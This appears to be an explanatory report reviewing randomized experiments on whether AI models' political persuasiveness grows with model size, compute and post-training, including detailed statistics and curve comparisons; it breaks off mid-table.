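# Does AI persuasiveness grow with model scale and post-training?

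## What does it mean to say that one model is more persuasive than another?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text and then produce text. Since 2024, researchers have used large randomized experiments to measure how much these models can change people's opinions, mostly about politics, and to find out why some models change them more than others. Two explanations get most of the attention, the size of the model and the extra training that developers give it after it has learned from text.

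The worry behind this research predates the experiments. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned that AI could shift persuasive power toward whoever is best placed to use it, and that widespread use of highly persuasive systems could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. Many abilities of language models have improved predictably as developers used more computation for training, a pattern called a scaling law. If persuasion follows the same pattern, models will keep getting more persuasive as they grow, and the few organizations that can afford the largest ones will gain an advantage.

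Persuasiveness may also level off. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (the Levers study, published in *Science* in December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that people may have hard psychological limits to how far argument can move them, and that nobody knows how long spending on computation can keep growing. They add that if special training matters more than size, a small free model on a laptop could become a strong persuader, and the capability would spread instead of concentrating.

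In this report, model B is more persuasive than model A if people randomly assigned to B end up, on average, closer to the position it argued for than people assigned to A. Model A may still do better with some people or on some issues.

### One experiment from start to finish

The Levers study recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants wrote a few sentences to show that they would engage, gave details such as age and party, and received a political issue at random. One issue was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if that made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, how much they agreed that it was a bad idea, and how much they agreed that it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating so that 100 always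 meant full agreement with the policy.

Participants were then randomly assigned to groups. In the first of the three experiments, three quarters talked with a model instructed to persuade them, one in twenty read a single persuasive message, and the remaining fifth formed the control group. Most of the control group also chatted with a model, but about something non-political (topics in the later experiments included cats, dogs and phones). Persuasive conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

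The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people the model tried to persuade and the control group. Researchers usually report it in percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, even in ways that nobody measured. Comparing them afterward accounts for anything other than the argument that changes opinions between the two ratings, such as having had time to think again.

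Suppose 400 people talk with model A and 400 are in the control group, and both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards, the model A group averages 59 and the control group averages 51. The model A group moved 9 points, but the control group moved 1 point without hearing any argument, so the effect is 59 − 51 = 8 points.

Repeating the study with another 800 people would have produced a slightly different figure. If final opinions have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/400 + 25²/400) ≈ 1.77. The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.77, or roughly 4.5 to 11.5 points. Adjusting for the first ratings helps to narrow the interval, because much of the spread in final opinions comes from differences in people's initial opinions. If the adjustment halves the unexplained spread to 12.5 points, the standard error falls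 to 0.88 and the interval runs from 6.3 to 9.7.

Suppose model B is also tested on 400 people, who finish at 61. Its effect is 10 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 11.7. To compare the models, we compare the two persuaded groups directly: 61 − 59 = 2 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 3.7. Model B is ahead, though perhaps by very little. This can be true even though the intervals for the two models' effects overlap. On the same assumptions, an experimenter would need about 1,200 people per model for the interval around a one-point difference to barely exclude zero. That is why these studies are so large. The Levers study counted 76,977 participants over its three experiments (42,357 distinct people, since some took part more than once).

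### Why results from different studies do not line up

Three other experiments are relevant to this question. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested written messages from 24 models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared leading commercial models with each other and with campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with debaters, canvassers and ordinary people.

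| Study | Persuasion | Control group | Issues | Opinion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message study | One text of about 200 words | No message | 10, US | 0–100, asked once, afterwards |
| Levers study | Mostly conversation | Mostly a non-political chat | 707 stances, UK | 0–100, before and after |
| Yale benchmark | Conversation | Mainly an unrelated video | 2, US | Five-point scale, recoded as support or no support |
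| Expert-persuader study | Conversation | A non-political chat | 10, UK | 0–100, before and after; also the share of opponents who switched |

One model can score as more persuasive than another just because the two were tested in different formats. In the Levers study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. If an old model were tested with messages and a new one with conversations, the new one would look more persuasive even if the two were equally good.

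A model's measured persuasive effect depends partly on the control group. Participants in an active control group do something similar to the treatment but without the argument, which cancels out any effect of spending several minutes with a fluent, polite chatbot. A passive control group does nothing, so the estimate includes that effect. The choice of control group probably changes the estimate only modestly, but many of the differences between models are also modest.

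The choice of issue matters more. In the single-message study, a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on average, with a standard deviation across issues of 2.3 points. The effect was small for affirmative action and much larger for veterans' healthcare. A study with only two issues can easily overestimate or underestimate the average effect. Participants' starting views also matter, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 can move only ten points higher. In the second experiment of the Yale benchmark, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The Levers study chose the model's stance at random, whether or not the participant already agreed with it. Its average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed.

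Studies also measure persuasion in different units. Chen, Kalla and Le counted any support for a policy as 1 and anything else as 0, so their average effect of 0.203 on immigration means that the share of supporters was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group. This isn't directly comparable to the typical result of the Levers study, which is about half as large but measures the average shift in attitudes. On a 0-to-100 scale, someone who moves from 45 to 55 becomes a supporter, while someone who moves from 5 to 35 still opposes the policy. When many people start near the middle, a modest average shift turns a lot of them into supporters.

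The expert-persuader study produced very different figures on the two measures. Both are correct, and a headline could use either. In the first experiment, the models beat the human groups by 4.6 to 8.2 points on the 0–100 scale. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24–34% for the human groups, a lead of 16.5 percentage points.

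Some researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of opinions so that they can compare results from scales of different lengths. The hypothetical 8-point effect becomes 0.32 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.40 if the participants are more alike and it is 20. Researchers cannot convert shares of supporters into points without the individual answers. It is therefore safest to compare two models within a single study, with the same issues, instructions and kind of participant.

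### Model size, compute and post-training

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. A standard approximation is

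C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with the same amount of text, took about 7.5 × 10²³, some fifty times less.

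Parameters and compute both measure model scale, but they can rank models differently. Llama3-8B took more than twice as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, because Meta trained Llama3-8B on far more text. For most commercial models, neither number is public. The Levers study relied on outside estimates for these models, mainly from the research organization Epoch AI, so any graph that plots GPT-4o or Grok-3 by compute is partly guesswork.

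Post-training is any training after pre-training that shapes how the model behaves. A model fresh from pre-training continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Companies use their own undisclosed methods, so two commercial models of different sizes will usually differ in post-training too, and comparing them doesn't show whether size or post-training made one more persuasive. To avoid this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same generic post-training on 100,000 example conversations. This generic training is different from persuasion post-training, which aims specifically to make a model more persuasive.

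### What a logarithmic relation implies

The evidence on scale comes mostly in the form of a logarithmic relation:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. Across all the models in the Levers study, the best estimate of b is 1.59 points. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations therefore adds 1.59 points and requires an extra 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding another 1.59 points requires an extra 9 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. Doubling the compute adds about half a point, whatever the starting point. The fiftyfold gap between the two Llama models is about 1.7 tenfold steps, so the predicted gain is 2.7 points.

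Hackenburg and colleagues plotted their single-message results in two ways. Persuasiveness rises in a straight line when each step on the axis multiplies the size of the model, but on an ordinary axis it rises steeply and then flattens. The flattening does not imply a ceiling, because a logarithm never stops rising, and a real ceiling would bend the straight line. Diminishing returns per operation are also compatible with steady progress over time. If compute grew tenfold every three years, for example, the line would imply a gain of 1.59 points every three years.

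Slopes from different papers aren't always directly comparable. Some researchers use the natural logarithm, and multiplying their slope by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in parameters also means more than a tenfold increase in compute if the amount of training text grows as well.

### Cheaper measures of persuasion

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to test some forms of persuasion, such as fraud, on anyone. Many researchers therefore have one language model argue with another, or have a model grade the arguments. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares fifteen models on nine such tests. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25 for all fifteen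 models and zero for the five most advanced, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

These scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. One test asks for paragraphs in support of a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Other tests closely track general capability. One of them ranked the models much as general tests of knowledge and instruction-following do (a correlation of 0.90). A test like that will show persuasiveness rising with general capability whether or not real people find the stronger models more convincing.

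Simulated audiences are also poor stand-ins for real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state a view and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Eight models judged whether each reply had worked. Half of the replies had, so random guesses would be wrong 50% of the time, and the models were wrong 41–46% of the time. A single person's reaction is hard for anyone to predict, and models might be better at estimating averages over many people. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans, which suggests a shared bias that adding more simulated judges would not remove.

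Asking real people whether an argument changed their mind is not much more reliable. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people often answer such questions by reporting their current opinion, not how it changed. In a poll they cite from Alabama's 2017 Senate election, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more likely to support him. Most of them presumably meant that they supported him anyway.

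Ratings of how convincing a message seems carry some information. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes. But people who like a message tend to agree with it, and that alone can produce such a correlation. The correlation therefore does not establish that the higher-rated of two messages changes opinion more, which a comparison of two models has to show.

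## Does a larger model write a more persuasive message?

Larger models write more persuasive messages on average, but the gain is small relative to the increase in model size, and much of it may come from small models failing to write a proper argument. The main evidence is *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the single-message study.

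### How the experiment worked

Of the 24 models, 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon). A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes. Models in a family usually have a similar design and training text, so comparing them comes close to changing size alone. The other two models were GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, both leading commercial models at the time.

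The researchers gave all the open pre-trained models the same generic instruction training, using 10,000 example requests with good answers. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they had compared Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama-2-7B with three versions they trained on different public datasets, and found no significant difference among the four. This suggests that the choice of generic training data did not matter much, although a pilot of that size could miss a difference of two or three points.

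Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten US policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college or privatizing more of veterans' healthcare, for a total of 720 messages. The three prompts differed only slightly in wording, and all simply asked for a persuasive argument. The human baseline was ten messages, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier study.

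In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults took part through Prolific. Each was randomly assigned one issue. Three quarters then read a message written by a model, one in twenty read the human message, and one in five read nothing. Afterward, everyone answered four questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale. The researchers sorted the models into four size groups and assigned equal numbers of people to each group, so about 2,400 people read messages by Claude 3 Opus, but about 350 read messages by each of the fourteen smallest models.

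### The slope and what it means

The researchers first estimated the effect of every message separately, by comparing its readers with the control participants who had the same issue. They adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge. They then fitted a line through all these estimates, with allowance for how noisy each one was:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − m)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, and m is its value for a model of average size. A model of that size moves opinion by 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48), and each extra unit of ln N, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in size, adds 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87). Multiplying the 1.26-point slope by ln 2 gives the gain per doubling in size, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase.

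| Change in parameters | Predicted gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| Tenfold | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 7 billion to 300 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 to 7.0 |
| 70 million to 72 billion | 8.7 | 4.5 to 13.0 |

It is less clear what model size the 5.77-point effect applies to. Hackenburg and colleagues give the average size as 37.9 billion parameters, which looks like an ordinary mean raised by the two largest models. If they averaged the logarithms of the sizes instead, as their description of the method suggests, the average model has at most 18 billion parameters. The slope is the same either way, so the line estimates the difference between two sizes better than the effect at any one size.

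The gain per tenfold increase in compute is also 2.9 points if larger models are trained on the same amount of text. If the text grows tenfold along with the parameters, compute grows a hundredfold, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute is half as large, about 1.45 points.

Size explains only part of the difference between messages. Among messages by the same model on the same issue, the true effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, slightly more than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. Models of equal size differed less, with a standard deviation of about 1 point.

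No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

### A small model that kept up

The line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. In direct comparisons, however, neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Llama-2-13B also performed about as well as the commercial models.

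A real difference between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus could have failed to reach significance, so the result doesn't show that persuasiveness stops growing at around 7 billion parameters. With about 350 readers for Qwen1.5-7B, 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus and the standard deviation of 25 points from the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The 95% interval then extends 2.8 points in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 2 points. On these assumptions, it would have detected a gap of 4.7 points about nine times in ten. The comparison is therefore some evidence that Qwen1.5-7B was closer to the largest models than the line predicts.

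This model was also one of fourteen with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and it attracts attention because it did well. With estimates this noisy, at least one of the fourteen will probably land well above the line by luck. The pattern across all 24 models is better evidence of a plateau than one model's success.

### Does the line bend?

The researchers added squared and cubed terms to the regression to look for the bend that a ceiling would cause. Neither term significantly improved the prediction, so this test gave no evidence of a plateau. It could easily have missed one, though, because the only models above 72 billion parameters were two commercial models to which the researchers assigned the same guessed size.

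They also compared five kinds of curve, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The table shows how well each curve fits, with lower numbers being better. AIC and BIC measure how closely a curve fits, with a penalty for each adjustable number in the curve. In a sample this large, the penalty is much heavier in BIC than in AIC. For the cross-validation error, the researchers repeatedly left out one language model, fitted the curve to the others and checked how well it predicted the missing one.

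| Curve | AIC, above the lowest | BIC, above the lowest | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic (the straight line above) | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

A log-logistic curve is S-shaped when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. It rises slowly among the smallest models, then faster, and finally flattens toward a ceiling, which the researchers estimate at about 12 points. This curve fits best, and its advantage over a straight line is substantial by AIC but negligible by BIC. The two also predict results for a model left out of the fit almost equally well, so the data suggest a ceiling but don't establish one.

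The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. On the log-logistic curve, growing from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters adds less than 1 point, and growing to 30 trillion adds 1.25 points. On the power law, the same growth could add as much as 5 points. Extending the original slope of 1.26 gives 2.9 points for 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 for 30 trillion. This is more than the power law gives, probably because the researchers fitted the five curves to individual participants' answers, and half of the AI group's answers came from people who read messages by the four largest models. The forecasts extend up to a hundredfold beyond the largest model in the data, so curves that differ only slightly within the data can differ widely at those sizes.

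### Why larger models did better

A model can be unpersuasive because its arguments are weak or because it sometimes fails to produce an argument. Suppose a message moves readers by 8 points when it contains an argument and by 0 when it doesn't. A model that always produces an argument would have an average effect of 8 points, while one that fails a quarter of the time would average 6. The first model would look more persuasive even though its arguments are no better.

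To check for this, the researchers gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages and agreed on 581 of 600 judgments. GPT-4 then scored the full set. It matched the agreed human ratings 96% of the time and was least reliable on whether a message took the right side, at 91.5%.

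Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. When the researchers added the score to the regression, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer significant, while the score still predicted persuasiveness. Message length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict which models were more persuasive.

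Size may help mainly because small models fail more often. This is consistent with an experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research. In that experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasive its language was when told to.

Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless treat the explanation as tentative, because they randomly assigned people to messages but couldn't randomly assign sizes or scores to models. A model that stays on topic probably also knows more and reasons better, and the score may partly reflect those abilities. With only 24 models, it is also hard to separate the effects of two traits that rise together. A more direct test would replace every failed message with a sound one by the same model and check whether the larger models were still more persuasive.

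A summary published by Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, is much less cautious. It states that the largest models had an edge only because they more often wrote a legible message on the right topic. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

If the explanation is right, making models larger cannot help in the same way, because the best models already have perfect scores. They might still improve in ways the score does not measure, since any argument that is legible, on topic and on the right side earns 3 points, however good it is.

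### How far the result extends

The relation between model size and persuasiveness held when the researchers excluded the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent. It also held when they adjusted for differences between model families.

The sizes of the two commercial models are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters as a cautious minimum and mentioned unconfirmed reports of about 1.7 trillion. The slope was similar when they assumed sizes up to and beyond 1 trillion. At 1.7 trillion, the log-logistic and logistic curves fit better than the alternatives by a wider margin, with AIC gaps of 15 to 25, because the same results at a larger model size require a flatter curve.

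However, the larger figure may be the wrong one to use, because the study measures size by active parameters, those a model uses to process each token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes leaked claims that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, most of them divided among 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each, and uses only two experts at a time. That would make about 222 billion active parameters, plus any that the experts share. If the leak is accurate and GPT-4-Turbo has a similar design, 300 billion is a sensible guess and the extra support for a ceiling largely disappears. The leak doesn't cover Claude 3 Opus.

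The commercial models also had their developers' post-training, while the open models had only the 10,000 examples. If a developer's training made its model less persuasive, the largest models would score too low and the line would be too flat. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, since such training would probably also harm abilities like creative writing, and both commercial models wrote every message they were asked for. That compliance rules out refusals, but a model can comply fully and still write in a more balanced or careful style than it otherwise would.

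The prompts contained no advice on how to persuade, the training did not target persuasion, and the models had no information about the reader. The ceiling of about 12 points, if there is one, therefore applies to models that nobody had tried to make as persuasive as possible. A 200-word message also leaves little room for a larger model to use its other abilities. For example, the model cannot respond to a reader's objection or find out why the reader disagrees.

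The slope also varied across the ten issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. If slopes follow a bell curve, a tenfold increase in parameters would change the persuasive effect by between −1 and 7 points on about 95% of similar issues, and a larger model would have no advantage on roughly one issue in fourteen. The researchers chose issues on which earlier experiments had persuaded people and neither party's supporters held extreme views. Effects may be smaller where opinions are more fixed.

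The sample skewed liberal, Democratic and female. If such people are easier to persuade, the estimated effects are too high for all the models, but the slope of persuasiveness with model size would change only if model size also affects these people differently than it affects others.

### From preprint to journal

The June 2024 preprint had "log scaling law" in its title. The published title has "diminishing returns" instead, a weaker claim, since many curves besides a logarithm have diminishing returns. The change makes sense because the published version includes the comparison in which a log-logistic curve fits best.

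The wording became more cautious elsewhere too. Task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models in the preprint's abstract, but is a "potential mediator" in the published paper. The prediction that further scaling "will not much increase" persuasiveness became "may not significantly increase". The preprint's discussion pointed to an imminent ceiling, while the published discussion raises only the possibility of one. Both versions report 5.77 points for the average model and a slope of 1.26, from the same 720 messages and 25,982 people.

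The experiment's models are more dated than its statistics. Chen and colleagues point out that even the most advanced ones are from 2024, and that participants saw only one message. Later experiments mostly use conversation. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range of 1.45 to 2.9 points that the single-message slope implies.

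## Does scale matter more in conversation?

Larger models may be better at answering objections and finding out why someone disagrees, which would make scale matter more in conversation than in single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested this possibility in both the single-message study and the Levers study. In conversation, larger models were more persuasive, by 1.6 to 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But the single-message results imply a similar or larger gain, so there is no good evidence yet that scale matters more in conversation.

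### The design of the Levers study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK and publicly registered their main plans for each one in advance.

| Experiment | Dates | Responses | Models compared | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 13 | Measure the effect of scale |
| Second | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | 5 | Test persuasion post-training |
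| Third | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 4 | Settle remaining questions with leading commercial models |

The first experiment had two rounds of conversation. In the first round, the researchers compared the 13 models on ten issues from YouGov polls, chosen because the public held moderate views on them. In the second round, they used only GPT-4o and collected conversations for training later models.

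After the first round, the researchers used a broader list of 697 policy stances, for a total of 707. About half came from topics on YouGov's website. For the rest, GPT-4o wrote two left-leaning and two right-leaning stances on each of 90 subjects, and the researchers removed any that were unclear or irrelevant. But most of the evidence on scale comes from the first round, which covered only ten issues.

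Each conversation lasted between 2 and 10 turns, and participants received the same pay if they stopped after 2. For every conversation, the researchers chose one of eight instructions for the model at random:

- give facts and evidence
- draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- tell stories
- point out that other people agree
- appeal to the person's moral values
- use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament
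- choose freely among all of these
- simply be as persuasive as possible

Some instructions worked better than others, but every model received the same mix, so the instructions do not explain the differences between models. The researchers also randomized whether the model received information about the participant.

### Conversation compared with a single message

In the first and third experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than a message by GPT-4o (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). The paper also reports the GPT-4o difference as 41% of the message's effect, but 2.94 is 48% of that effect (6.1 points), so the figures in points are safer to use.

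The conversations were more persuasive, but these results don't show that the back-and-forth was the reason, because a nine-minute conversation also contains more text and more arguments than a 200-word message. Comparing conversations with essays of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found in two studies of controversial US issues that interacting with people was not clearly more persuasive than showing them a generic message. The studies could have missed a modest advantage, and their issues and form of interaction differed from those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage for conversation with two models in separate experiments, with both intervals well above zero, so the advantage is well established for conversations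 like theirs.

### How much scale adds

The analysis of scale covers 17 models, none of which had persuasion post-training. Some models appeared in more than one experiment, so there are 22 estimates of how far a model moved opinion relative to the control group. The researchers fitted a line to these estimates:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + adjustment for the experiment

The adjustment allows the average effect to differ between experiments. The slope b therefore depends on comparisons between models in the same experiment, with the same issues and control group.

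| Models | Estimates | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 22 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned models | 12 | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with developer post-training | 10 | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The researchers planned the analysis of all the models in advance, but not the two separate analyses. Even so, the ten chat-tuned open models give the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale. They all received the same generic post-training, so any difference in persuasiveness between them must come from pre-training.

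The table shows how each of the ten did in the first experiment. The last column gives the prediction from the chat-tuned line, 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute / 10²¹).

| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 1.24 | −0.02 to 2.51 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 25.9 | 1.68 | 0.52 to 2.83 | 3.02 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 57.6 | 3.07 | 1.86 to 4.28 | 3.65 |
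| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 | 4.45 to 6.42 | 4.50 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 | 3.88 to 5.89 | 5.05 |
| Llama3-8B | 720 | 5.24 | 4.20 to 6.29 | 5.66 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 | 6.28 to 8.42 | 5.71 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 | 5.13 to 7.38 | 6.13 |
| Llama3-70B | 6,300 | 7.95 | 6.80 to 9.10 | 7.38 |
| Llama3-405B | 36,450 | 8.70 | 8.09 to 9.31 | 8.78 |

Part of the slope comes from the smallest models, which barely persuaded anyone. They may often have failed to argue properly, as small models did in the single-message study. But persuasiveness still increases with scale among competent models. Llama3-405B was 3.5 points more persuasive than Llama3-8B in the first experiment and 2.2 points more in the second, which used the broader list of issues. An unweighted line through the ten models in the table has a slope of 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Without the three models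 below 7 billion parameters, the slope is 1.6.

Participants who quit partway through could have distorted these estimates. If those who disliked a weak chatbot left early, it would look more persuasive than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. The slope for chat-tuned models was still 1.83, and the slope for all models fell only from 1.59 to 1.58.

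Pre-training differed among the ten models because Alibaba and Meta used different text for Qwen and Llama. The 1.83 points may therefore partly reflect better text as well as more computation.

### Why the flat line for commercial models is hard to interpret

Among models with developer post-training, the estimated gain from scale is close to zero, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that scale stops mattering once a company has trained its model well.

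The main problem is that these models differ in post-training as well as in scale. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 1.8 points, and that model B has ten times the compute of model A. If model A's developer has found a training method that adds 3 points, A will be 1.2 points ahead even though the benefit of scale is unchanged. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute did differ by about 3 points. The newer version was also more persuasive than Grok-3, which had an estimated twelve times as much compute.

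The commercial-style models also covered a narrower range of compute. Within any one experiment, the largest took at most about 80 times as much compute as the smallest, compared with about 5,000 times for the chat-tuned models. This made any effect of scale harder to detect.

Finally, much of the compute data is guesswork. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied an outside estimate for GPT-4 by ten because people in the industry had suggested that ratio. Random errors in compute estimates tend to make a slope look flatter than it is.

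The interval for models with developer post-training runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so it includes the 1.83 points estimated for chat-tuned models. When the researchers fitted both groups together, which gives a more precise comparison, the slope was 1.39 points lower for models with developer post-training (95% interval 0.11 to 2.72 points lower). The two slopes therefore probably differ in this sample. The analysis cannot show whether scale matters less for these models or post-training obscures its effect.

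The slope for all models mixes the two groups. It is the planned result and describes how persuasiveness rose with compute among the models tested. The chat-tuned slope better shows what happens when scale changes and post-training stays the same.

### A straight line or a curve?

If persuasion in conversation had a ceiling, the line would bend. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a bend by comparing the straight line with a flexible curve that can change direction wherever the data support it. They used cross-validation again, this time checking how much probability the line and the curve each gave to an estimate left out of the fit. Testing on left-out estimates makes the comparison fair, because a flexible curve always matches the data used to fit it at least as well as a line does.

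The score is the logarithm of that probability, added up over all the estimates.

| Models | Better predictor | Lead in score | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Line | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| Chat-tuned models | Curve | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Models with developer post-training | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |

For all models together, the lead is far smaller than its standard error, so the comparison favors neither the line nor the curve. For chat-tuned models, the curve's lead of 2.48 means that it gave the missing results about twelve times as much probability overall as the line did. This lead is nearly two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers had decided to keep the line unless the curve was significantly better, so they kept it.

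The paper's "preference for a straight line" is therefore a default in the group that matters most. In the table of models, the three smallest fall below the line, two of the middle-sized ones are well above it, and the largest is almost exactly on it. Persuasiveness seems to rise quickly up to about 32 billion parameters and more slowly after that, much like the S-shaped curve that best fitted the single-message results.

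With only twelve estimates, this could easily be chance. The effect rose by 0.75 points from Llama3-70B to Llama3-405B, while the line predicts a rise of 1.4. But the margin of error on the observed rise is about 1.3 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with both the predicted rise and no rise.

The researchers also suggest that scale may have mattered more for earlier generations of models. This cannot be true if the trend is a straight line, because a tenfold increase in size then adds the same number of points at any size. It could be true only if the gains shrink as models grow, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best.

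### "Diminishing" and "reliable" returns

The two studies describe the effect of scale differently, but both descriptions fit the same logarithmic relation. In the single-message preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported "sharply diminishing returns" and described the leading models as barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. In the Levers study, they concluded that scale may deliver reliable increases.

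Returns to scale are diminishing in the sense that each additional training operation adds less persuasiveness as compute grows. Training Qwen1.5-7B took about 1.6 × 10²³ more operations than training Qwen1.5-0.5B, and the larger model was 4.2 points more persuasive. Training Llama3-405B took about 3 × 10²⁵ more operations than training Llama3-70B, an increase nearly 200 times as large, but the larger model was only 0.75 points more persuasive.

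Returns can be both reliable and diminishing, because "reliable" refers to the evidence that the slope is above zero. For chat-tuned models, even the low end of the interval is 1.42 points per tenfold increase.

The emphasis also shifted between versions of the Levers paper. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues introduced their main conclusion with "Contrary to popular concerns", which could suggest that scale hardly matters. The abstract of the accepted version omits this phrase and adds that scale and personalization had smaller effects than post-training and prompting.

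### Comparing the two slopes in the same units

The slope is 1.26 per unit of ln N for single messages and 1.83 per tenfold increase in compute for chat-tuned models in conversation. Because the units differ, the larger number doesn't by itself show that scale matters more in conversation.

As in the previous section, converting the first into the second depends on how much the training text grows along with the model.

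| Assumption about training text | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
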